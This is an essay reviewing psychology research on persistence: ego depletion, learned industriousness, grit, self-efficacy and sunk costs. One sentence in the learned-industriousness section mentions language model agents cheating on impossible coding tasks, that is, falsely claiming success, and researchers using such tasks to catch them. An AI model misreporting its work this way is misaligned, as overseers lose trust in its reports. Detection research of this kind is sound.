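The best-known use of unsolvable puzzles is the 1998 experiment by Baumeister and colleagues that launched the limited-supply theory of self-control. Hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh baking, with sweets and radishes in front of them. Some could eat the sweets, while others had to eat only radishes. Both groups then worked on tracing puzzles that had no solution. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes on average, the sweets group after about 19, and a third group that had skipped the food after about 21.

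Baumeister and colleagues concluded that resisting the sweets had used up self-control the students needed for the puzzles. But having to eat radishes with sweets in front of them may also have made the students less willing to help the experimenter.

Many similar experiments followed, but the evidence then weakened, as Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) describe in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*. A first meta-analysis of 198 studies found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Later analyses corrected for journals' preference for positive results. One found an effect no different from zero, and another, which was stricter about which tasks counted as self-control, found 0.24.

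The largest test that timed quitting used data collected for another purpose. In Many Labs 3, 20 research teams gave students a half-hour series of tasks in random order to see whether results change over the academic term. One task was a set of anagrams, some of them unsolvable, and another was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (Vadillo, Gold and Osman, 2018) compared people who did the Stroop task before the anagrams with those who did it afterwards. If self-control runs down with use, the first group should have given up on the anagrams sooner.

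In an analysis of 2,062 people, doing the Stroop task first made almost no difference to how long they worked on the anagrams. The estimated reduction was about half a second, and a drop of more than about seven seconds would be hard to reconcile with the data. People who went straight from the Stroop task to the anagrams didn't quit reliably sooner either. Earlier studies using impossible anagrams had found an average effect of 0.46 standard deviations, and a sample this size would almost certainly have detected an effect half as large.

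A defender could object that 63 Stroop trials aren't very tiring. Vadillo and colleagues reply that some earlier studies had reported depletion after shorter versions, and that conflicting words clearly slowed people down. They leave open whether depletion isn't real or timed anagrams can't detect it. The anagrams may be insensitive, because people persisted almost as long late in the session as early on. The correlation between position and persistence was −0.05, a drop of about 11 seconds from the earliest to the latest position they analysed.

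Two larger collaborations planned their tests of depletion in advance. One of them tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories in 2016 and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a significant result in only two laboratories. People in the depletion group had to press a key when a word contained an "e", unless another vowel was next to it or one letter away. Baumeister and Vohs replied that this takes little self-control unless people have first got used to pressing the key for every "e". But the experiment that the 2016 test copied had found an effect without building up that habit first. Dang reanalysed the 2016 data and found depletion among participants who said they had put more effort into the task, but those participants may also differ in other ways.

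In 2021, Kathleen Vohs, one of the theory's defenders, published a test she had led with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Each laboratory used one of two procedures chosen as good tests of the theory. The planned analysis found an effect of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Including people whom the plan had excluded raised the effect to 0.08 and made it significant. If the true effect is that small, it can't account for the 1998 result, where the radish group worked less than half as long as the others. Baumeister and colleagues still defended the theory in a 2024 review, which emphasized people conserving their energy more than running out of it.

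The remaining defense of the theory is that most experiments were too short. Radel and colleagues had people do the Stroop task for an hour, with either mostly conflicting words or none. They then measured how much people slowed down on a second task when a circle appeared on the opposite side of the screen from the correct key. In the first study, with 82 people, the delay grew from 17 to 25 milliseconds after the harder hour and didn't reliably change after the easier one. But the harder group happened to start with a smaller delay, so some of the increase may be a return to normal. A second study, in which 52 people did both versions, found no effect.

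The 2016 experiment and the two by Radel and colleagues measured performance on a task that people had to finish, so they can help show whether self-control gets worse with use, but not whether tired people quit sooner.

### When hard work makes people persist

*Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) predicts nearly the opposite of depletion. It argues that when effort leads to a reward, the feeling of effort itself becomes less unpleasant, much as a sound that comes before food becomes attractive to an animal. Someone who has been rewarded for hard work should then work harder at other things too.

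Some of his evidence comes from rats. Wenrich and colleagues fed one group of rats after every run down an alley and another group after every fifteenth run. Both groups then learned to press a lever that delivered food on every press. When the lever stopped delivering food, which made the task roughly equivalent to an unsolvable puzzle, the rats that had been fed after every fifteenth run pressed it more than the others.

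Eisenberger and Leonard ran a similar experiment with students in 1980. One group solved difficult anagrams, another solved easy ones and a third only read the answers. Each student in a fourth group was paired with one in the first, and got an easy anagram whenever their partner solved a difficult one and an impossible anagram whenever their partner failed. The fourth group therefore had the same sequence of successes and failures as the first, but without having to work for the successes. Everyone then tried unsolvable visual puzzles, and the group that had solved difficult anagrams persisted longest.

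The fourth group makes it unlikely that success alone explains the result. But the groups had also learned different things about puzzles. People who solved difficult anagrams had learned that a puzzle can look hopeless for a while and still be solvable. People in the fourth group had failed every puzzle that wasn't easy, so they might reasonably expect less from the next hard one and quit sooner, even if effort felt just as unpleasant to everyone.

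In 1983 Eisenberger and Masterson tested whether hard work also makes people less likely to cheat. Students first did difficult maths and visual problems, easier versions of them, or nothing. They then worked silently on anagrams that were almost impossible to solve in the time allowed. After each anagram, the experimenter showed them the answer and they marked whether they had already found it. They never had to give their own answer, so they could cheat. Most did, but those who had done the difficult problems falsely claimed fewer solutions. Eisenberger and Shank replicated this in 1985 with a different opportunity to cheat.

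Expectations about puzzles can't explain this result as easily. If solving hard problems had made students more confident or more skilled, they should have claimed more solutions, not fewer. But they might have felt less need to impress the experimenter because they had already done something difficult.

The two outcomes come from separate experiments. The cheating experiment gave everyone a fixed time for each anagram, so it couldn't show who would have quit early. The persistence experiment offered no obvious way to cheat. Together they suggest that rewarded effort makes people slower to quit and less willing to take shortcuts, but they can't show whether the people who would have quit are the same ones who cheat when quitting isn't allowed. An experiment could test this by letting people leave each anagram whenever they like and mark their own answers. Impossible tasks are useful because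 any claimed success must be false, and researchers now use impossible coding tasks to catch language model agents cheating in the same way.

Learned industriousness and depletion could both be true if hard work tires people for a while but makes effort less unpleasant in the long run. That does little to reconcile these experiments, because the second task came straight after the first. It may matter whether people succeeded at the first task, since solving a difficult problem is rewarding, unlike resisting biscuits. The industriousness results with students come largely from Eisenberger's own group, and need a large, planned test like the one depletion has had.

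### What the clock measures

Researchers often measure willpower by how long people spend on an unsolvable puzzle. *Decomposing Self-Control* (Steimke, Stelzel and colleagues, 2016) compared this measure with others in 116 people. Participants worked through four solvable anagrams of increasing difficulty and then an unsolvable one. The researchers timed how long each person spent on the first anagram they couldn't solve. Participants averaged just under six minutes but varied widely. Those who described themselves as more self-controlled didn't persist longer (correlation −0.06), and persistence was also unrelated to how well people ignored disgusting pictures in another task.

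Only 44 of the 116 people reached the unsolvable anagram. The other 72 gave up on one that had a solution, so the times came from different puzzles. Each person was also timed only once, which makes the measurement noisy. These problems could hide a modest link with self-control. Still, MacArthur's 1955 review found that correlations between different tests of persistence were usually positive but low.

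Belief that the puzzle has a solution probably matters more. In Feather's experiment, the 60 men's estimates of their chances of success tended to rise at first and fall only later, even though they had solved nothing. They may have felt that they were getting better at the puzzle. Someone who feels this way could persist without any willpower, because they expect to succeed soon.

Belief can have a very large effect on when a solver should quit. The table gives the quitting time, in minutes, for the anagram in the earlier stopping-rule example.

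| Belief that a solution exists | Alternative worth 0.3 a minute | Alternative worth 0.6 a minute | Alternative worth 0.9 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 95% | 21 | 17 | 15 |

A suspicious student with something better to do should leave after one minute, while a trusting one with nothing else to do should stay for 21 minutes, even though both follow the same rule and have equal willpower. Experimenters don't usually hand out impossible puzzles without saying so, so an ordinary volunteer's estimate of the chance that the puzzle is solvable may be nearer to 95%.

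The value of the alternative is often as unclear as the belief. Weiner points out that even a very achievement-minded person may drop a task when someone attractive walks past. In many of these experiments, the alternative to the puzzle is another puzzle or the end of the session, and the experimenters don't measure how much participants value it. Boredom could shorten or lengthen persistence, because a boring puzzle is harder to bear but a dull waiting room makes the puzzle more appealing.

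People may also carry on because they think they should. In an experiment Weiner published in 1965, 60 male students could stop a symbol-copying task whenever they liked and go back to rating advertisements. Half succeeded on every trial and half failed on every trial. Of the 60, 23 never chose to stop. Weiner suspected that they thought the experimenter cared more about the copying task and that a good participant would keep at it. This motive is hard to remove from a laboratory because the experimenter, who wants to know how long participants will last, is usually nearby.

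### Time limits and hidden impossibility

Most experiments have a time limit because they can't let people continue indefinitely. Many Labs 3 stopped people working on the anagrams after 240 seconds, when 366 of the 2,062 were still trying. Some of them might have quit a few seconds later, and others might have continued for half an hour. If the Stroop task had cut someone's persistence from 20 minutes to ten, their recorded time would still have been 240 seconds.

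In the 1998 study, even the radish group lasted about eight minutes on average, so a four-minute limit could have hidden much of the original difference. Vadillo and colleagues got virtually the same result when they excluded the 366 participants who reached the limit, but this removes the most persistent people without showing how long they would have lasted. A better analysis would record them as having persisted for at least 240 seconds. The limit can't explain the whole null result, though, because more than four-fifths of the sample quit before reaching it, and depletion should have made at least some of them quit sooner.

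The missing solution causes a more basic problem. Every minute spent on an unsolvable puzzle is wasted, so the person who scores as most persistent has wasted the most time. Staying may have been reasonable given what they believed, but the time alone doesn't show whether someone had good reason to continue or ignored signs that the puzzle was hopeless. A student who counts the lines at each corner of the square, realises that nobody could trace it and hands it back after thirty seconds would score among the least persistent.

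Timing people on unsolvable puzzles therefore can't show whether persistence is worthwhile. Researchers could find out by mixing solvable and unsolvable puzzles, telling people truthfully how many of each there are, and paying them a known amount for leaving. Payne and Duggan's jar puzzles already came with accurate odds. With enough solvable puzzles in the mix, researchers could also check whether the people who stay longest on the unsolvable puzzles solve more of the solvable ones, and whether the extra solutions are worth the time.

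## Questionnaire studies of grit and self-efficacy

Psychologists can measure a few minutes of persistence by timing someone on a puzzle, but they can use questionnaires to study persistence over the months or years that people spend on a course, a job or a degree. Grit questionnaires measure how persistent people say they are in general, while self-efficacy questionnaires measure whether people believe they can do a particular task.

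Angela Duckworth, who also helped develop the opportunity-cost model of effort, introduced grit with three colleagues in *Grit* (2007). They defined it as "perseverance and passion for long-term goals". In their questionnaire, people rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale. Some statements measure perseverance of effort, which means working hard despite setbacks, such as "Setbacks don't discourage me". Others measure consistency of interest, which means sticking with the same goals. People score higher on consistency if they reject statements such as "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one".

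The second part doesn't quite measure persistence. Someone who drops a goal because a better one came along gets a lower score, although a forward-looking stopping rule would recommend dropping it. People may also overstate their persistence. Marcus Credé, a critic of the research, pointed out in *Much Ado About Grit?*, an interview with Chad Aldeman, that few people will say they give up easily, even if they know they do.

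### Who leaves West Point

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, start with six weeks of punishing summer training. Duckworth and colleagues gave the grit questionnaire to two entering classes, of 1,218 and 1,308 cadets. *The grit effect* (Eskreis-Winkler, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports that cadets who scored one standard deviation higher had 62% higher odds of staying. Grit predicted staying better than admission test scores, rank at school or self-control.

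Most cadets stay, however gritty they are. In one study, about 94% finished the summer, which is their first six weeks. *The relationship between grit, resilience and physical activity* describes another class over the full four years, in which 1,310 cadets entered and 1,046 graduated, so 20% left. If these classes are typical, about three in ten of the cadets who leave do so in the first six weeks.

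Odds ratios are easy to misread here because so few cadets leave in the summer. The odds of finishing are the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing, so a 94% chance means odds of nearly 16 to 1. Doubling those odds to 31 to 1 raises the chance only to 97%. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2016) pointed out in *Much Ado about Grit* that Duckworth and Quinn (2009) had confused odds with chance when they described an odds ratio of 1.99 as making cadets "99% more likely" to finish. The true increase was about 3%. The chance of leaving, however, fell from 6% to about 3%, which is a large difference when predicting who quits.

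Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, repeated the test with 11,258 cadets over a decade. Cognitive ability was the best predictor of academic and military grades, but grit and physical ability were better predictors of who would finish summer training and who would graduate. Cadets with higher cognitive ability tended to have less grit, and Pinker (2019), in *New Evidence for the Power of Grit*, reports that completion rates dropped among the very brightest and fittest.

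Opportunity cost could explain this drop, which Pinker calls a paradox. Cadets with outstanding test scores can probably get into another good university, so they give up more by staying. Admissions could also explain why cadets with higher ability tend to have less grit. If West Point accepts people for a mixture of strengths, anyone it accepts with weaker test scores probably has another strength, which could be determination.

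Selection also makes cognitive ability look less important than it is, because nearly everyone at West Point scores high on it. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* found that, in a broad sample of the German population, grit's links with income and job prestige were about a third as strong as those of cognitive ability.

### Soldiers and sales staff

Quitting is more common in the 24-day selection course for the US Army's special operations forces. Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues followed 677 candidates, excluding those who withdrew for medical reasons, and 58% finished. If an average candidate had a 58% chance of finishing, their results imply that a candidate one standard deviation higher in grit had about a 65% chance. The chance was about 67% for the same difference in intelligence and about 70% for the same difference in physical fitness.

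They also gave questionnaires to sales staff at a timeshare company. Six months later, 45% of the 442 who completed them were still making sales. One standard deviation more grit raised the odds of staying by 40%, even after the researchers accounted for conscientiousness, the personality trait of being organised, hard-working and reliable. Having already worked there longer had a much larger effect, nearly tripling the odds. The company's records didn't distinguish people who had quit from people on sick or maternity leave, so some of the apparent quitters may have come back.

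Grit may matter more at the start of a course than later. *Predicting ranger attrition*, a study of Army Ranger selection, found that personality scores better predicted who would leave in the first week than who would leave afterwards. Physical ability was the strongest predictor overall, even though the Army had already screened candidates for it.

### A small effect and an old trait

Credé and colleagues combined results from 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. Grit correlated at 0.18 with academic performance, and its link with staying in a job or course was also modest. At that correlation, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average grit would also perform above average academically, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

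This is close to the original finding by Duckworth and colleagues that grit explained an average of 4% of the differences in success, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.20. Even then, the effect was smaller than popular accounts suggested.

The more serious criticism is that grit may be conscientiousness under a new name. Credé and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the two, after correcting for noise in both questionnaires. Among the sales staff, the uncorrected correlation was 0.64, and the same kind of correction raises it to about 0.8. Once the analysis accounted for conscientiousness, overall grit added almost nothing to predictions of academic performance, though perseverance of effort still added something. Minnigh, Sanders and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Grit as a predictor of academic performance: Not much more than conscientiousness*.

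Duckworth's group had always described grit as one part of conscientiousness, so the overlap doesn't refute them. They argue that grit adds stamina in pursuing the same goals for years. The sales study gives this some support, as do two studies that followed schoolchildren in Finland and China. According to *Putting the Goal Back into Grit*, grit, and especially perseverance, predicted the children's later achievement after the researchers accounted for earlier achievement and for conscientiousness or self-control.

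Jachimowicz, Wihler and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why grit requires perseverance and passion to positively predict performance* that the problem lies in the questionnaire. It leaves out passion, because someone can keep the same interest for years without caring much about it. Across 127 studies, they found an average effect on performance of only 0.13, but a larger one where independent coders thought participants would care about the activity. In their survey of 422 employees at a technology company, grittier employees got better ratings from supervisors mainly when they felt as passionate about their work as they wanted to be. This combination explained only another 2% of the differences in ratings, which supports the theory but would do little to help an employer predict performance.

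The dispute over the name makes little difference for predicting quitting, because a recruiter would learn roughly the same thing from either questionnaire about who is likely to stay.

### Staying too long

Grit researchers usually count persistence as success. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2015) looked for situations in which it was a mistake. In one experiment, people had a limited time to solve as many anagrams as they could, and some were extremely hard or impossible. Grittier people attempted fewer anagrams, apparently because they wouldn't move on from the hard ones. In a game, grittier people were more likely to keep playing when they were losing, even when they risked losing money. Lucas told USC Today that researchers had paid little attention to the downsides of grit.

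Grittier people also felt more positive about the game and had higher expectations of it, which partly explained why they stayed. If leaving pays $1, winning pays $2 and losing pays nothing, anyone who thinks they have a better than even chance of winning should stay. A gritty player who stays could therefore be following a sensible rule that ignores what they have already put in, but overestimating their chances.

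Credé and colleagues suggest that grit helps most when a task is hard but well defined, as in basic military training. On a new or poorly defined problem, people need to abandon approaches that aren't working. Their example is Albert Einstein, who spent years on work that rested on an earlier mathematical error and made progress after consulting better mathematicians.

All of this evidence is correlational, including the experiments by Lucas and colleagues, because none of the studies manipulated people's grit. The nearest to causal evidence comes from a classroom programme in Istanbul that Alan, Boneva and Ertac evaluated in 2019. In randomly chosen primary schools, teachers taught children to set goals, to see ability as something that can grow, and to treat failure as useful feedback. The children then chose between an easy arithmetic task with a small prize and a difficult one with a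 larger prize. Children who had taken the programme chose the difficult task more often and were more likely to go back to it after failing. Two and a half years later, they scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on a maths test.

So teaching can make children more persistent, at least for a while, but it is less clear that the programme changed a general trait. Children who are told that practice improves ability have a reason to expect more from another attempt, and that should make them persist longer even if their personality hasn't changed.

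### Believing that you can do it

Albert Bandura introduced self-efficacy in 1977. He argued that it affects which tasks people take on, how hard they try and how long they keep going when things go badly. It comes mostly from their own past successes, but also from watching others, from encouragement, and from bodily feelings such as tension. Unlike grit, it can differ from task to task, so someone may be sure they can learn Spanish but sure they can't learn to drive.

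Bandura separated self-efficacy from the belief that doing the task will bring the desired result. A patient may be confident that they can do their exercises every day but doubt that the exercises will help their back. For someone solving the anagram CALLER, self-efficacy is the belief that they can find the word if there is one.

Expectancy-value theory combines beliefs like these with what success is worth:

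motivation = expected chance of success × value of success.

Suppose a student sees an 80% chance of passing an easy course worth 10 to them and a 30% chance of passing a hard one worth 40. Multiplying chance by value gives 8 for the easy course and 12 for the hard one, so the student should prefer the hard one. Because the two are multiplied, confidence can't make up for a goal that someone doesn't care about. Jacquelynne Eccles and her colleagues found that schoolchildren's confidence in maths better predicted their grades, while how much they valued maths better predicted whether they would take more of it. A student may therefore drop maths despite being sure they could pass.

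Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation is an early version in which the value of success depends on the odds of succeeding. In the formula above, value is independent of those odds, so more confidence always means more motivation.

### Does confidence cause persistence?

Multon, Brown and Lent combined studies of students' self-efficacy in 1991 and found an average correlation of 0.34 with persistence. Self-efficacy therefore explains more than three times as much of the variation in persistence as grit, with a correlation of 0.18, explains in academic performance. This comparison overstates self-efficacy's advantage, because researchers typically ask about confidence in the specific task they are about to measure, while they use grit scores to predict outcomes as different as spelling contests and marriage. The studies also measured persistence in different ways, including time on a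 task, the number of problems attempted and the number of terms completed. The number of problems attempted partly reflects ability, since a good student will attempt more in an hour than an equally persistent weak one.

Ability could produce the whole correlation. People who are good at something have usually succeeded at it before, which makes them confident and also gives them better reasons to carry on. In 2013, Sitzmann and Yeo tried to address this by combining studies that had followed the same people over repeated attempts. When a person was more confident than usual, their next performance was somewhat better (a correlation of 0.23). But people also improve and grow more confident with practice. After Sitzmann and Yeo removed these steady trends, the correlation fell to 0.06, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Past performance correlated more strongly with later confidence,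 at 0.40 before the same correction and 0.30 after it.

This is strong evidence that confidence mostly follows performance. It is less informative about quitting, because performance and persistence are different things, and people who have given up often have no later performance to measure.

Experiments that change people's confidence without changing their ability are more direct. In 1979, Weinberg, Gould and Jackson had people hold out a leg for as long as they could, in competition with someone secretly working for the experimenters. Some participants heard that their opponent had a knee injury, and others that the opponent was a track athlete. The experimenters made sure that every participant lost. Those who thought their opponent was injured held out longer than the others, even after losing once. So a belief can keep people going after they fail, although this belief was as much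 about beating a particular opponent as about their own endurance.

### When confidence reduces effort

Jeffrey Vancouver and his colleagues argued that confidence can also make people do less. In 2002, they found that students who felt more confident while repeatedly playing a code-breaking game became overconfident and made more logical errors. Players whose confidence the researchers raised did worse afterwards. In 2006, Vancouver and Kendall followed students through a series of exams. Students who were more confident than their classmates tended to do better, but when a student was more confident than usual, they planned less study, reported studying less and scored lower.

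Vancouver, More and Yoder combined both effects in 2008. In their model, someone who doubts they can reach a goal with an acceptable amount of effort doesn't try. When they are just confident enough to accept the goal, they expect it to take a lot of work, so they put in the most effort. As their confidence grows further, they expect to need less effort and put in less.

Suppose a student must solve 12 problems to earn a prize that is worth five hours of their time.

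| Problems the student expects to solve in an hour | Hours they expect to need | Hours they set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |

This is the effort ceiling from the heart studies, with low confidence in place of high difficulty. It explains how researchers can find opposite results. Encouragement that moves a student from two problems an hour to three raises their time from nothing to four hours, while encouragement that moves them from four to six cuts it from three hours to two. Effort would therefore rise with confidence in a class with many students near the threshold, but fall in a class of strong students. Vancouver, More and Yoder found the predicted pattern when students played a computer game. Students invested little at low confidence, and as confidence rose, their investment jumped and then declined.

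Setting aside one hour instead of four isn't quitting if one hour is enough. But a student who expects to solve 12 problems in that hour and solves only four will stop with eight left, unless they check their progress. Schmidt and DeShon found in 2010 that confidence was associated with worse performance when people couldn't easily tell how well they were doing, and with better performance when they could.

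Confidence can make people quit sooner for another reason when a task might be impossible. The anagram example in the table is the same as before, with a 50% chance that a solution exists and an alternative worth 0.6 a minute. The only difference is how quickly solvers think they would find a solution if there were one.

| Believed chance of finding an existing solution each minute | When the solver should quit |
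|---|---|
| 10% | Straight away |
| 15% | After 3 minutes |
| 20% | After 4 minutes |
| 40% | After 4 minutes |
| 60% | After 3 minutes |
| 80% | After 2 minutes |

A solver with little confidence in their own ability never starts, while a very confident one starts but soon concludes that the puzzle has no solution, because they would have found it by now. Confidence that a solution exists always makes the solver stay longer. A questionnaire with only the question "How confident are you that you will solve this?" does not separate these two kinds of confidence, so its answers could correlate with either longer or shorter persistence.

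### Staying for months and continuing now

A person has one grit score for every task, so the score can't explain why they finish a marathon but abandon a tax return. It may also not measure the persistence that psychologists time in the laboratory. An article from the Association for Psychological Science raises the question of whether minutes spent on an unsolvable anagram reflect the same trait as years spent pursuing a goal. Steimke and colleagues found no link between anagram times and scores on a similar questionnaire about self-control. But Silvia (2013) recorded the heart activity of 40 young adults during a self-paced mental task and found stronger signs of effort in those with higher perseverance scores, so the trait may show up in how hard people work before it shows up in when they stop.

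A trait can matter over months and still be nearly useless for predicting what someone will do today. Suppose a cadet of average grit has a 6% chance of leaving during the six-week summer, a grittier cadet has a 3% chance, and the risk is the same every day. On any given day, about 15 in 10,000 average cadets would leave, compared with about seven in 10,000 gritty ones. Someone who predicted each morning that a cadet would stay would almost always be right without looking at the cadet's grit score, even though average cadets would be twice as likely to leave over the whole summer.

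A cadet's risk of quitting probably changes from day to day. A cadet who fails a test may lose much of their confidence in an afternoon, and their belief about whether they can finish training should then predict quitting better than a personality score. Grit and confidence may also be connected, since Lucas and colleagues found that grittier people expected to do better in a game they were losing. The West Point studies measured grit before training began, so they can't show whether gritty cadets kept going because they still thought they could finish or despite thinking they couldn't.

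## Experiments on sunk costs and whether the effect is an error

A cadet in the fifth week of West Point's summer training has already done a month of hard work and can't get it back by leaving. That month may itself be a reason the cadet stays, regardless of grit or confidence. To detect a sunk-cost effect, an experimenter has to vary how much people have already put in while keeping their future prospects the same. Several of the best-known experiments do this only partly.

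### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly gave discounts to some people buying season tickets to Ohio University's theatre in 1982. The final sample had 18 people who paid the full $15, 19 who paid $13 and 17 who paid $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 in the $13 group and 3.29 in the $8 group. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't reliably differ.

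Everyone had asked for a season ticket before hearing about any discount, so the full-price group shouldn't have been keener on theatre to begin with. But the statistics are weak, because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction. Neither comparison would be significant at the usual 5% level with a two-tailed test. A $2 discount also reduced attendance about as much as a $7 one, which is odd if people respond to how much they have spent.

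Most of their other experiments asked students to imagine a decision. In one, the student was president of an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish their own plane. When the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested putting $1 million into the same idea, only 10 of 60 agreed. Raising that sum to $10 million gave the same result, 10 of 60. The gap is large, but the stories differ in more than the money already spent, because the first plane was also nearly finished.

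In another hypothetical choice, students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then noticed that both trips fell on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. When other students imagined winning both trips and then learning the prices, 44 of 86 chose Michigan, even though they had paid for neither. Many may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

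A story about two identical frozen dinners is a cleaner test. In it, the student has paid $3 for one and $5 for the other, has cooked both, and can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner, and 2 would eat the $3 one. Past spending swayed some students, but they lost nothing by it because the dinners were identical.

Arkes and Blumer think that people want to avoid appearing wasteful. If so, sunk costs should sometimes stop people from spending. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's press, 50% faster than the company's own, for $10,000. Among students told that the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press, compared with 53% of those told that it had just spent the $200,000 on a press of its own.

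They also describe an explanation from prospect theory, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a gain or loss of *x* dollars feels as good or bad as √*x*. Watching a football game feels worth +4, and sitting through a blizzard to see it is like losing $16, which feels like −4. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent about going. Someone who paid $9 and still feels that loss gets −√9 = −3 by staying at home and 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1 by going, so they go. The blizzard adds only 2 to the pain of losing $9, instead of the 4 it would add for someone with a free ticket. The explanation holds only if the person hasn't yet written off the price of the ticket.

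### Staw's investment role-play

The other founding experiment, in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), is about responsibility. Business students played an executive at a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, should receive $10 million for development, and others read that someone else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million.

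Staw saw this as people justifying their earlier decision. Students' prior opinions could also explain it. Those who chose a division presumably thought it was the more promising one, while many of those who inherited the choice would have disagreed with it, and five bad years should weaken a favourable opinion but not necessarily reverse it. However, this explanation can't easily account for why choosing the division made little difference when it had done well.

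Schultze and colleagues (2012) found evidence that participants who were responsible for the first choice judged the information they had found in a way that favoured reinvesting, and that this bias partly explained their extra spending. Continuing may be reasonable given such a view, in which case the mistake lies in how they formed it.

Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition that had produced the $13 million, and their participants either cut the failing division's share or split the money about evenly. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's story to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more than in the original. They found no escalation either. Participants invested more in whichever division was doing better.

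Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Explaining a choice may be part of what commits people to it. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support for Staw. In an experiment with 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that it could occur without them. Personal responsibility probably makes some people spend more on a failing choice, but the role-play doesn't produce this effect reliably enough to predict what a particular manager will do.

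### Finished options and unfinished projects

Researchers distinguish utilization decisions, about whether to use something already bought, from progress decisions, about whether to put more into something unfinished. A theatregoer deciding whether to use a ticket faces the first kind, and Staw's executive faces the second. Someone who chooses the more expensive of two ski trips still goes skiing, whereas someone who abandons a half-built plane gets nothing for the money. A sunk-cost effect in utilization decisions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people will persist with a failing project.

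The meta-analysis by Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) covers both kinds of decision, and later researchers cite it as evidence that people who have spent more money feel a larger sunk cost. Combining studies gives a more certain estimate of the average effect but can't remove a flaw that the studies share, and much of this research relies on imagined scenarios. Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Negrini, Riedl and Wibral tested the same people with imagined scenarios and with a task that measured what they actually did. Participants showed the usual effect in the scenarios and the reverse in the task.

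The evidence also differs by what people have spent. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes findings on money as largely consistent and findings on time as more volatile. The evidence for mental effort was poor until recently. Cunha and Caldieraro (2009) reported that people who had put more mental work into choosing a product were more likely to stay with it when a slightly better one appeared. Otto (2010) failed to reproduce this in direct replications.

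### One more arithmetic problem

The earlier work on effort all used finished options. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) tested unfinished projects, first with 36 people in a laboratory and then with 89 online. Each project had a stated 40% to 60% chance of success, and successful projects could earn a dollar. To invest in a project, a participant had to attempt an arithmetic problem, such as 5 + 7 − 4 + 3, in a few seconds. Some projects then ended, while others required a second problem. Participants saw that problem's difficulty and a new chance of success before deciding whether to continue. They knew that their answers didn't affect whether a project succeeded.

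The figures in the table are calculated from the published statistical model. They show how often a typical online participant would agree to the next problem when the chance of success was 50%.

| Work already done on the project | Next problem is easier | Next problem is harder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 48% |
| One easier problem | 96% | 86% |
| One harder problem | 93% | 93% |

People were much more willing to do a problem if they had already done one for the same project. The laboratory experiment showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. But the comparison with new projects isn't quite fair, because accepting a new project meant more work on average. Two-thirds of projects turned out to need a second problem, so someone who always carried on would solve about 1.7 problems per new project accepted, while someone who agreed to continue had exactly one left. Even a person who ignored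 past effort would therefore have had a reason to be more willing to continue than to start.

Comparing the two lower rows avoids this difficulty, because everyone there had done one problem and had one left. When the next problem was hard, people were more likely to continue if the first had been hard too. When the next problem was easy, more prior effort didn't make them more likely to continue, and the rate in the table is slightly lower. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that people may have been so willing to do easy problems that past effort made no difference. A hard problem may also look worse straight after an easy one, or solving one hard problem may make people feel ready for another. Bogdanov and colleagues couldn't rule out this last explanation because they didn't ask participants how confident they were.

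Harder problems also took longer, though only slightly, by an average of 70 milliseconds in the laboratory and two milliseconds online. The people who took longest over hard problems showed the largest increase in willingness to continue, which could reflect either more effort or more time. The experiments suggest that past effort can affect people's choices, but the clearest evidence comes only from projects whose next step was hard.

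### Does waiting make people wait longer?

The largest dispute about time as a sunk cost began with an experiment on mice, rats and people. Sweis and colleagues (2018) had the rodents move between four feeding sites, each with a different flavour of food, and had the people move between four galleries of short videos. At each stop, a tone or a download bar indicated a random delay of up to 30 seconds. Subjects could skip the offer or accept it and start the countdown, and they could still quit while waiting. Sessions had a fixed length, so waiting for one reward left less time for others.

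Mice, rats and people who had accepted a wait for a reward were less likely to quit if they had already waited longer, even when the time left and the reward were the same. For example, they were less likely to quit 15 seconds into a 25-second wait than five seconds into a 15-second wait, although ten seconds remained in both cases. Sweis and colleagues interpreted this as sensitivity to sunk costs.

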